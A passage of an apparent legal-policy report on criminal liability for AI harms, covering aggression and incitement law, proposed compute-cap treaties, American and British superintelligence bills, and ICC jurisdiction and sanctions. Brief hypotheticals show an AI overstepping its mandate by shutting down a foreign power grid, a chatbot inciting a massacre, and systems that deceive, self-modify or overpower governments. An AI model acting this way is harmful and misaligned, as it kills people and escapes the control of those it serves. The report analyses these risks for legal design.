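Carpenter's 2025 proposal for adapting the crime of aggression to AI would keep responsibility with humans but make it easier to prove. Carpenter starts from the problem, as Coco describes it, that investigators may struggle to trace an AI-enabled cyber operation to a person or state, especially when outsiders can manipulate the system. This difficulty is part of Carpenter's case for applying strict liability to the most hazardous attacks.

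Suppose a president authorises an AI system to defend the country's networks, and the system responds to an intrusion by shutting down a neighbour's power grid, killing thousands. At present the president would not be guilty of aggression, because the Elements of Crimes require the accused to have known the facts that made the use of force unlawful. Strict liability would remove that defence and give leaders a strong reason not to hand such decisions to systems they cannot predict, but a leader could also be convicted of aggression for a war they were trying to avoid. A fairer version might punish leaders who knowingly let an AI system use force against another state without human approval. Neither version would cover AI companies, except for company heads who effectively directed a state's political or military action.

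The Rome Statute punishes incitement to genocide even if no genocide follows. According to Chatham House, liking, sharing or hosting other people's posts may count as incitement, but the person must intend to destroy the targeted group. If a chatbot called for a massacre that none of its makers wanted, nobody would have incited genocide in the legal sense.

States could create an offence of knowingly leaving such a system in operation. It would be less grave than incitement with genocidal intent, and its drafters would have to distinguish calls for genocide from ordinary hate speech, which the present incitement offence does not cover. They should also consider where to put it, because adding it to Article 25, alongside the existing rule on incitement, would again require 110 ratifications. If it were instead added to the definition of genocide in Article 6, it would bind each state that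 accepted it.

### The reckless release and dangerous development cases

No mode of liability would support a prosecution in the AI version of the reckless release. The managers did not intend the deaths or regard them as virtually certain, so they did not commit murder. Their engineers did not commit murder either, so there was no crime for the managers to have ordered, assisted or failed to prevent. The "should have known" standard is unavailable for the same reason, even though it seems well suited to people who ignore warnings.

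The result could change if a customer intended the harm. Suppose the testers had warned that the system would help people engineer pathogens, and the group in the deliberate release case used it to do so. The firm would then have contributed to a crime, but a general warning would not prove that the managers knew of this group's plans. If the police had identified the group to the managers, who then kept its account open, a prosecutor could plausibly charge them with contributing to the crime.

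In the dangerous development case, nobody has committed or attempted a crime, so no mode of liability applies. The law of attempts is somewhat unclear for software. Chatham House asks whether writing harmful code would be a substantial step towards a crime, or whether someone would also have to test the code or direct it at a target. The answer would matter if police wanted to arrest a group before it finished building an AI system intended to kill people. It would not affect leaders who think their system has a one in ten chance of ending humanity and sincerely hope that it will not.

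## Proposals since 2023: AI treaties, national bans and a crimes against humanity convention

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed ways to stop people like the leaders in the dangerous development case without amending the Rome Statute. Some want a treaty in which governments agree to ban the most powerful AI systems, and others want national laws that make building such systems a crime. Governments are also negotiating a convention on crimes against humanity, which would require its members to prosecute those crimes in their own courts.

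### AI treaties

Most of the AI proposals concern artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody can reliably predict how capable a new system will be, so two draft treaties mainly limit the computation developers use to train one. The treaties measure this computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

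Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty whose members would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ operations, both civilian and military. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would be legal if their developers showed that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. Members would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the computation used. They would declare where they keep large numbers of advanced chips, review the limits every year and report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council.

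The draft creates no offence for individuals and sets no penalty. Members promise only "appropriate measures" to enforce it, so one government could imprison executives who broke the ban while another fined their companies. Members would also negotiate to set up an international agency to check whether states complied and to adjust the limits, but the draft does not give it power to prosecute anyone.

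In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training AI with more than 10²⁴ operations and require the coalition's approval for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict some research, because developers can make AI more capable by improving their algorithms. Computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in monitored facilities.

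Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would stop dangerous research through "legal prohibitions" and verification. They expect governments to draw on past experience of restricting work on nuclear and chemical weapons. The agreement would operate through its member governments, so a researcher who broke the rules would presumably face a national court.

The limit on chips would make a good basis for a criminal offence. Someone who hides 5,000 of them in a warehouse knows what they are doing, and prosecutors could prove the violation by counting the chips, without having to persuade judges that an unfinished AI system could kill people. Breaking the research restrictions would be much harder to make a crime, because a mathematician may not know that a new result will help someone train a more powerful system. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible,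 but a criminal court would still need a precise list of forbidden topics.

The training limits are clear but imperfect measures of danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so their agreement would forbid training another system on that scale. As algorithms improve, developers will also be able to build more capable systems below the limit. Both drafts therefore allow states to change the limits. A criminal law could also let its limits change without punishing anyone retroactively, as long as each new limit applied only to later training runs.

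Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, has since made a less detailed proposal. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls on the United States to ban superintelligence at home and lead other countries into an agreement to do the same. If anyone outside the agreement tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. These measures would pressure states and companies, but Miotti does not propose prison sentences or an international court.

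Miotti gives a good reason to think governments could enforce a ban. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and satellites can easily spot the largest data centres. But Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make superintelligence much easier to build in secret within a few years. If a treaty took as long to negotiate and ratify as the aggression amendments, its main method of detection might stop working before it came into force.

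### What an AI treaty could borrow from the Court

Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons are an incomplete model for AI, because private companies do much of the work that a ban would have to stop. Pearce therefore argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that the drafters of an AI treaty should also study the International Criminal Court, which enforces international rules against individuals.

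Pearce worries mainly that a company could break the rules in a country with weak regulation and then profit from the resulting system everywhere else. No national regulator can inspect all of a multinational company's operations. Pearce therefore wants some international oversight and a penalty for breaking the rules, and suggests two features of the Rome Statute as models.

Under complementarity, an international body would act only when national authorities failed to. This would suit AI fairly well, since governments would be more willing to accept oversight that they could avoid by enforcing the rules themselves. But it requires an international body with real powers, which the treaties proposed so far do not clearly provide. The body could be a court, or an agency with the power to inspect a data centre or fine a company when the national regulator refused to act.

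The other is the set of duties in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, which requires members to cooperate with the Court by arresting suspects, searching premises, handing over evidence and freezing assets. An illegal training run might use engineers in one country and a data centre in another, for a company registered in a third, so investigators would need help from all three. Such duties don't ensure cooperation, however, as the Court's members have failed to arrest dozens of suspects.

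Pearce does not claim that the Court could prosecute dangerous AI development. It cannot try companies, and people may see the crimes it now covers as far more heinous than building a forbidden AI system. Pearce also concedes that it is "improbable" that states would agree to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. Pearce therefore focuses mainly on how to design a new treaty, assuming that governments have already agreed to limit AI.

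Pearce's example of a workable penalty is the fine under the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring. Pearce gives the fine as €35 million, but for companies the maximum is 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, which is a more serious threat to a large AI developer. However, the Act's bans deal with present harms and do not forbid building superintelligence.

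### The American bill

National law could deal with the dangerous development case without a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress on 23 September 2026. It would ban any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaties.

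*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one. The first covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. Stan's account of the bill's text describes the first kind slightly differently, as a system that outperforms humans in most domains. The difference could decide a criminal case, because a system might match people at many tasks without outperforming them at most.

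Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. The ability to deceive is a poor basis for a criminal offence. A chatbot that can write a convincing spy novel can probably also deceive someone, so developers would need to know what level of this ability is banned.

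People who violated or tried to get around the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning the authorities would dissolve them.

The sponsors' summary does not specify a mental element. When a criminal statute omits one, American courts usually presume that Congress meant to require some guilty knowledge. In 1994, for example, the Supreme Court held that a man with an unregistered machine gun was guilty only if he knew it could fire automatically. By the same reasoning, prosecutors would have to prove that a developer knew what the system could do, but not that the developer knew the law defined it as superintelligence. A team that created such a system by accident might be innocent of developing it but guilty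 if they then put it into use.

The penalties would also apply to attempts. In American law, an attempt normally requires intent to commit the prohibited act. Some companies have publicly stated their aim of building superintelligence, which could help prove intent before anyone has built one. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing it as "a superintelligence research company".

This would make the dangerous development case much easier to prosecute. The leaders could be guilty before anyone was hurt, even if they had hoped nothing would go wrong. Because they are in the United States, American courts could try them, while the International Criminal Court largely could not. But the law would not stop a rival in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Casar acknowledged that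 some people opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement, and the bill would require the government to seek such an agreement.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, who thinks the "most likely outcome" of the present course is an existential catastrophe. Cappelletti also reports that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

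### The British bill

A British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, sets out the mental element in much more detail. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote the draft with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would make it a crime to work intentionally towards such a system, or to act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing one. Individuals could be imprisoned for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. In most cases,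 the court would also have to order the system's destruction.

A developer would be reckless if there was a substantial risk of creating a superintelligence and the developer either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. This is broader than recklessness in most criminal law, because it covers people who never considered the risk. Managers could not avoid being found reckless by telling their safety staff to stop writing reports, and ignoring warnings would also count against them.

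The draft also makes the risk easier to prove. Courts would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved one of several "precursor skills", such as hacking, manipulating people or designing weapons without meaningful human direction. In the dangerous development case, prosecutors could rely on test results showing that the system had become much better at hacking. They would not have to prove that it could end humanity. Having to prove this was the main difficulty in applying an offence like ecocide to AI.

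The draft achieves this by covering much ordinary work. Suppose a security company trains an AI system to break into hospital networks on its own, so that hospitals can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. The company is deliberately improving a precursor skill, which the draft counts as facilitating superintelligence. Its engineers could in principle face life imprisonment, and the benefits of their work would be no defence. Prosecutors might never bring such a case, but people should not have to depend on that. It would be safer to reserve life sentences for people who tried to build a superintelligence or knowingly ignored a serious risk of doing so, and to punish other breaches with fines.

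Another provision addresses the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread across many teams. Anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence would also be guilty of it. Individuals could defend themselves by showing that they did not intend to take part and could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to. The provision would reach executives who had divided up the work to keep everyone ignorant, but it would also require junior engineers to prove their innocence.

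The bill has little chance of becoming law. Bills from individual MPs very rarely pass without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the government to back the bill, but it said that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government was, however, exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

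### A convention on crimes against humanity

A different project would strengthen the law on existing international crimes. Worldwide treaties require states to punish genocide and the gravest war crimes, but no equivalent treaty covers crimes against humanity in general. In 2019 the International Law Commission finished draft articles for one. On 4 December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to convene a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate the convention. A preparatory committee met in New York in January 2026 and is due to meet again in April 2027.

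The convention would rely on existing courts. Under the draft articles, each member would have to make crimes against humanity an offence in its own law, with penalties that reflect their gravity. If a suspect was on its territory, wherever the crime took place, it would have to send the case to its prosecutors or hand the suspect over to another state or an international court. Members would also have to help one another with evidence and extradition. A member that thought another was breaking the convention could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, unless either had opted out of that procedure.

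This would help most with the deliberate release. If the group's leader fled to a country that had joined the convention but not the International Criminal Court, that country would have to prosecute or extradite the leader. At present it might have no legal duty to do either. The United States, China or India could accept such a duty without joining the Court, so the convention is a more promising way to close gaps between countries than an amendment to the Rome Statute.

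The draft also goes further than the Rome Statute by asking states to make companies liable where appropriate. Each state could choose criminal, civil or administrative penalties. A company that knowingly supplied a militia with an AI system for selecting civilians to kill could therefore be punished, as could its executives.

The convention would not cover the other two test cases, because it copies the Rome Statute's definition of crimes against humanity, which neither case meets.

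States could change the definition of crimes against humanity during the convention's negotiations, which would avoid the Rome Statute's amendment procedure. The best-known proposed additions are gender apartheid, forced marriage and the slave trade, all of which involve deliberate abuse of identifiable victims. None of them would cover dangerous AI or a pathogen that escaped by accident. A government could still propose a provision that does before the text is final, but many states want the definition to match the Rome Statute's, so that their courts and the International Criminal Court apply the same law.

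### The routes compared

The table includes the European Union's AI Act as an example of regulation already in force.

| Route | Who is bound | What is banned | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | States | AI above 10²⁴ operations, human-level AI and superintelligence | Member governments | Left to each state |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | States in a coalition led by the United States and China | Training above 10²⁴ operations, some research and large unmonitored groups of chips | Coalition governments and inspectors | Apparently left to national law, with possible sanctions on states that stay out |
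| Miotti's 2026 proposal | States | Superintelligence | Member governments | Export controls or sanctions against outsiders |
| American bill | People and companies | Superintelligence, and advanced AI during the pause | A new federal department and American courts | Up to 20 years in prison, or the "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| British bill | People, companies and the government | Superintelligence and some of the work leading to it | The government and British courts | Up to life in prison, or fines for companies |
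| Crimes against humanity convention | States | Crimes against humanity | National courts | Set by national law |
| European Union AI Act | Mainly companies | Certain uses of AI | Regulators | Fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover |

### Whether regulation would work better

Many people who take the risks of AI seriously doubt that a ban with long prison sentences is the right response. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting superintelligence but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. The think tank ITIF (2026) called the bill a profound mistake, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. This is an objection to the ban itself, so it would apply equally to a ban enforced with fines.

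A better argument against criminal law in particular is that the risks are so uncertain. Suppose some experts think a planned system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and others think 30 per cent. A regulator can reasonably refuse a licence until the developer provides better evidence, but a criminal court can hardly find someone guilty beyond reasonable doubt when experts disagree so widely about whether the conduct was dangerous. A wrongful conviction is also a worse mistake than wrongly refusing a licence, because it could send someone to prison for decades rather than delay a product.

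Licensing also works earlier than prosecution. Under the American bill, companies would have to submit their plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it to the public. The regulator could learn from each application and change its rules within months. Each change to an international crime would take years of negotiation, and prosecutors would usually hear about a dangerous project only after somebody reported it.

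Civil liability, under which victims sue for compensation, has the advantage that it can make a company pay, which the International Criminal Court cannot do. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce examined how English private law applies to AI and found that employers could be liable for harm from their employees' use of AI, and professionals for using it without reasonable care. The taskforce also found that businesses could in some cases be liable without any fault, for example under the rules on defective products.

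But civil liability is badly suited to the largest disasters. If the reckless release killed 300,000 people and courts awarded £1 million for each death, the company would owe £300 billion. Few companies could pay that, and one that would go bankrupt at £10 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a £300 billion disaster than a £10 billion one. After human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large accidents, but no insurer could cover the worst ones.

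Fines have a similar weakness. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of £20 billion expects a superintelligent system to earn it £500 billion. The British bill's basic fine of 10 per cent of turnover would be £2 billion, or 0.4 per cent of those earnings. The order to destroy the system would matter much more, because it would eliminate the earnings. Executives might still gamble on not being caught, and prison is one of the few penalties that shareholders cannot bear for them.

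So criminal law seems most useful for enforcing regulation. Companies could apply for licences and argue with regulators about uncertain risks without anyone facing prison, but it would be a crime to train a large system without a licence, hide chips from inspectors or fake safety tests. These offences are easy to define, and people seldom commit them by accident. The British bill, for example, would punish deliberately concealing information from the authorities with up to two years in prison.

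This arrangement depends on a government that wants to enforce its own rules. A government racing to build superintelligence itself could license its favoured company, ignore the warnings and keep the results secret. The British bill would bind the government as well as private developers, but a later Parliament could repeal it. An international crime would be most valuable against leaders protected by their own state, but they would also be the hardest for an international court to arrest.

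## Jurisdiction over states outside the Court and the dispute with the United States

A crime of reckless release or dangerous development would matter most in the United States and China, where the leading AI developers work, but neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court. Article 12 of the Rome Statute determines when the Court can still try their citizens. The American government is using sanctions to press the Court's members to narrow that power.

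### Territory and nationality under Article 12

Unless the Security Council refers a situation, the Court can act only if the "conduct in question" occurred on the territory of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, or if the accused is a national of such a state. Ships and aircraft count as territory of the country that registered them, so the Court could try someone who released a pathogen on a Japanese airliner over the Pacific. The victims' nationality does not matter, so the Court could not try an American who killed a thousand French tourists in New York.

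AI companies in California employ many Canadian, British and French citizens. Under the nationality rule, the Court could try a Canadian manager for a crime committed entirely in San Francisco, but not an American who made the same decision. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its work there takes place on a member's territory, whatever the nationality of its staff. Companies also rent data centres around the world. If managers in Shenzhen ran a system on servers in Ireland, a prosecutor could argue that part of their conduct took place in Ireland, but judges might hesitate to base a trial on the location of a server that the managers had never thought about.

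A non-party state can accept the Court's jurisdiction by declaration, including over past events. The declaration applies to all crimes relevant to the situation, so the state cannot single out its enemies. The American or Chinese government could make such a declaration after a catastrophe at home, but it would more likely hold its own trials, and the Court would then have to defer to them.

### The Bangladesh/Myanmar rulings

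In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Myanmar has never joined the Court, but Bangladesh has. On 6 September 2018 pre-trial judges held that the Court has jurisdiction if at least one element or part of a crime takes place on a State Party's territory. Deportation requires victims to cross a border, and the Rohingya completed that crossing in Bangladesh.

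Another panel authorised an investigation on 14 November 2019. It read "conduct" in Article 12 as the physical rather than the mental element of a crime, and held that at least part of that conduct must occur in a State Party. The judges noted that many countries try people for crimes that begin abroad and end at home, and saw no reason why states could not give the Court the same power.

Even under these rulings, the Court had no jurisdiction over killings that took place wholly inside Myanmar, although prosecutors could use them as evidence of the wider attack. In 2024 the prosecutor applied for a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing, the head of Myanmar's armed forces, alleging deportation and persecution, as Mark Kersten notes in Justice in Conflict. The International Court of Justice found in November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide, but that court rules on the responsibility of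 states and cannot convict individuals.

### Whether deaths abroad are part of the crime

Suppose the group in the deliberate release scenario is entirely American, never leaves the United States, and releases its pathogen at San Francisco airport. Passengers carry the disease to Paris and Tokyo, and thousands of people die in each city.

The prosecution would argue that the deaths in Paris and Tokyo are elements of the crime, because murder requires that the accused killed someone. The 2019 decision supports this argument, because the judges gave killing as an example of a crime in which the consequence forms part of the conduct. The Court could then follow the reasoning of the Myanmar case and try the group for the deaths in France and Japan, but probably not for murders that took place entirely in California.

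An older case is closer to the reckless release. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch for manslaughter, and France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in 1927, because the officer's alleged carelessness had taken effect on a Turkish ship. The precedent is somewhat weak, because the president's casting vote broke a tie among the judges and states later reversed the rule for collisions at sea by treaty.

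A defence lawyer could argue from the wording of the Rome Statute that the group's conduct ended at the airport and the deaths in Paris were only its consequences. Article 12 refers to the place where the "conduct" occurred, and Article 30 distinguishes conduct from consequences. The lawyer could add that deportation is a special case because it can only happen across a border. Both rulings also came from pre-trial judges, and the 2019 panel did not set out how the test would work for every other crime.

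The prosecution still seems to have the better argument. If only the place of the physical act mattered, the Court could not try someone who fired a missile from a non-party state into a member's capital, which the drafters can hardly have wanted.

Many other harms would only be effects of a crime. If an AI system killed people only in China but the disaster also bankrupted German firms and terrified the German public, the Court would have no jurisdiction, because bankruptcy and fear are not elements of any crime it can try. Indirect deaths are harder to classify. An attacker in Shenzhen might use AI to wreck an American insulin factory, leaving patients in Kenya to die months later. Their deaths could be an element of extermination, which includes depriving people of medicine, but the prosecution would have to prove that the attacker meant to kill such patients or was virtually certain they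 would die.

The table shows how Article 12 would probably apply, assuming that the conduct was otherwise a crime under the treaty.

| Situation | Link to a State Party |
|---|---|
| Americans release a pathogen in California and people die in France | Probably, through the deaths in France |
| Americans release it and people die only in the United States | None |
| A Chinese firm's AI system kills people in South Korea | Probably, through the deaths in South Korea |
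| A disaster in China causes only financial losses in Germany | None |
| A Canadian manager takes part in a crime committed in California | Yes, but only for the Canadian |
| Americans develop a dangerous system in California and nobody has yet been hurt | None |

An endangerment offence could make the territorial problem worse. If the crime is complete as soon as a pathogen escapes from a laboratory in California, later deaths in France are not elements of it. Defining the crime this way would avoid disputes about deaths in member states that had not accepted the amendment, but it would put a leak in a non-party state outside the Court's jurisdiction.

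Drafters could respond by creating a second, more serious offence for dangers that lead to deaths. They could also make danger to people in other countries an element of the crime, so that a firm in Shenzhen that endangered people in Seoul would arguably commit part of the offence in Seoul. No court has ruled that a danger exists wherever the endangered people live. If courts accepted that, endangering all of humanity would be a crime in every member state, and judges might doubt that Article 12 was meant to give the Court such broad jurisdiction.

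### The American objection

The United States signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but never ratified it. According to a White House fact sheet from President Trump's first term, President George W. Bush authorised the diplomat John Bolton to "unsign" it in 2002. Since then, the main legal objection has been that a treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it. In August 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced sanctions on four Court officials, saying they had pursued Americans or Israelis "without the consent of either nation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio announces sanctions against four more International Criminal Court officials*. Trump also objected to the prosecutor's "broad, unaccountable" powers in his *Statement on the International Criminal Court's Decision*, an earlier response to a ruling on Afghanistan.

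The objection is most persuasive when the accused acted on behalf of a state. Trying a general for carrying out a government's policy comes close to judging the policy, and states normally submit such disputes only to courts that both sides have accepted. Afghanistan could always prosecute foreigners for crimes on its own territory, but the United States never agreed that Afghanistan could transfer this power to judges in The Hague whom Americans have no part in electing.

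The usual reply is that the Rome Statute imposes no duties on the United States. It allows the Court to try individuals for crimes committed where a member state could try them itself. An American who kills someone in Paris can be tried in a French court without Washington's consent, and nothing obvious stops France from sharing that power with other countries. The Nuremberg judges reasoned similarly when they held that the Allies had done together what any one of them could have done alone. The American position has also been inconsistent. In 2023 President Biden ordered officials to share evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine with the Court, although Russia is not a member either.

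The reply works well for a private company, because trying an executive who recklessly released a pathogen would not require the Court to judge American foreign policy. It works less well for a new crime. Genocide is a crime everywhere, under rules that bind states whether or not they join the Court, whereas a crime of dangerous development would exist only by treaty. An American engineer could complain of being tried for work that was legal at home, under a rule the United States had rejected. Deaths in a member state would weaken that complaint, since countries have always punished people who cause deaths on their territory, but would not remove it.

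### The Security Council and the veto

The Court needs no link to a State Party when the Security Council refers a situation to it, but the Council has done so only twice, for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Both resolutions exempted nationals of other non-party states who took part in operations there that the Council or the African Union had authorised. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria that the other thirteen members supported.

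A permanent member can veto a referral even if its own citizens are the suspects. The UN Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on coercive measures, which include referrals. The United States could therefore block a referral over a leak in California, and China could block one over a leak in Shenzhen. A referral is more realistic for a disaster in a small non-party state without a powerful ally, but most advanced AI development takes place elsewhere.

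### Immunity for heads of state

Under Article 27, official immunities do not prevent the Court from trying anyone, including a serving president. China argued at the Assembly in 2023 that this article binds only States Parties, and that under general international law a serving head of state has absolute immunity from criminal jurisdiction. It also cited Article 98, which bars the Court from asking a country to hand someone over if the handover would breach that country's duty to respect a third state's immunities. In 2024 China extended its immunity argument to heads of government and foreign ministers.

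The Court's appeals judges rejected this kind of argument in 2019, when they held that heads of state have no immunity from international courts under customary law. The case concerned Jordan's failure to arrest Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, during a visit. The judges reasoned that immunity prevents one state from judging another as its equal, which does not happen when an international court holds the trial. Critics can reasonably answer that two states cannot cancel a third state's rights by setting up a court together. The judges also relied on the Darfur referral, which obliged Sudan to cooperate, but no such referral covers Russia or the United States.

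The heads of private companies have no such immunity. It would matter if a president ordered a state laboratory to build a system that its scientists thought might kill millions. An exemption for sitting leaders would end when they left office, which would give them a strong reason to stay in power.

### Getting suspects to The Hague

Even when its jurisdiction is clear, the Court depends on governments to make arrests. Arab News' *International Criminal Court has Putin, Netanyahu in its sights* reports that Mongolia, a member, gave President Putin a red-carpet welcome despite its duty to arrest him. South Africa and Kenya had earlier refused to arrest al-Bashir. The Court cannot try suspects who are absent, although its judges can sometimes confirm the charges against them. About a hundred countries have also signed agreements with the United States promising not to hand over Americans to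 the Court.

An American AI executive wanted by the Court would probably be safe from arrest in the United States. A warrant would still be a serious burden, since the executive would risk arrest in Britain, Japan, South Korea or almost anywhere in the European Union, where the company probably has offices and customers. This gives the Court more influence over business leaders than over militia commanders who never travel.

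### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A strike that day on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the American campaign used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The use of AI in the campaign is much better established than its role in this strike. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know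 if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and quotes him as saying that a human makes the final decision. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether an AI system selected the school, failed to flag an error or played no part in the mistake.

The ordinary grounds for the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction do not cover the strike. The United States, Israel and Iran signed the Rome Statute in December 2000, but none of them ratified it. The children died in Iran, and any suspects would presumably be American or Israeli. By contrast, the Court can pursue Israeli leaders over Gaza because Palestine is a member. The Court might have jurisdiction over the strike if someone made a crucial decision at a base in a member state, or if a suspect also held a member state's citizenship, but there is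 no public evidence of either.

Iran could accept the Court's jurisdiction by declaration, though this would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution for their conduct in the war. The United States could veto a Security Council referral. Prosecutors would also need to prove intent, which the war crime of attacking civilians requires. If the people who approved the target honestly believed the school was a military site, they would not have committed that crime, whether the error came from an outdated map or an algorithm.

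### Sanctions on officials and on the Court

President Trump authorised the present sanctions in Executive Order 14203 on 6 February 2025. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, put the order into effect through its *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025). On 7 February, dozens of member states reaffirmed their support for the Court in a joint statement from the Government of the Netherlands (2025). The sanctions initially targeted individuals. In December 2025, for example, the United States barred two appeals judges and their families from entering the country and blocked any assets the judges held there, according to JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025).

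In July 2026 the United States made dismantling the Court its stated aim. Rubio promised to take it apart "brick by brick, if necessary", but JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) points out that only the member states can dissolve it. The Zoryan Institute, a human rights research centre, describes six measures that were under consideration, including calls for states to withdraw and pressure on those that rely on American military protection. In August the U.S. State Department's *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026) announced sanctions on the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer.

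On 9 October the United States sanctioned the Court as an institution, having already sanctioned 17 people under the order. IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the measure blocks the Court's property under American jurisdiction. Until 7 April 2027, temporary licences allow transactions that keep the Court running, and separate licences cover computer services, pensions and detainees. According to Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026), the sanctions will also cut the Court off from US dollars and American banks.

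These measures could hinder a case about AI. Much of the evidence about a disaster in California would be on American companies' servers, and a company that helped the Court examine it might be breaking American law. Prosecutors might get copies from a European subsidiary or a former employee, but without the developer's help they would struggle to reconstruct how a complex system behaved.

European governments could respond with the European Union's blocking statute, which can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen called it the "nuclear option". The statute would not force American banks or software companies to serve the Court, and a European bank subject to both the statute and American sanctions might accept a fine at home rather than lose access to dollars.

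### What the United States wants

According to Kersten, the United States wants members to amend the Rome Statute so that the Court can never try a citizen of a non-party state, wherever the crime took place. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, reports that the United States also demands immunity for heads of state and an end to the investigation in Palestine.

More than half of the world's people live in non-party states, so the exemption would be very broad. The Court would lose jurisdiction over the Americans in the airport example and over Min Aung Hlaing. It also could not try Americans or Indians who travelled to Paris and released a pathogen there, although French courts still could. Kersten expects that the warrant for Putin would also "evaporate", but that would probably depend on whether the amendment applied to existing cases.

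In May, Trump suggested to President Xi that the United States, China and Russia oppose the Court together, ThePrint reported, citing the Financial Times. On 19 November the two men and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. In the text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents called state consent and officials' immunities "of paramount importance" and agreed that the Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. Reuters described the declaration as a call to exclude sitting heads of state from the Court's jurisdiction, but it does not explicitly request an exemption or propose an amendment.

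### The resolution of 7 December

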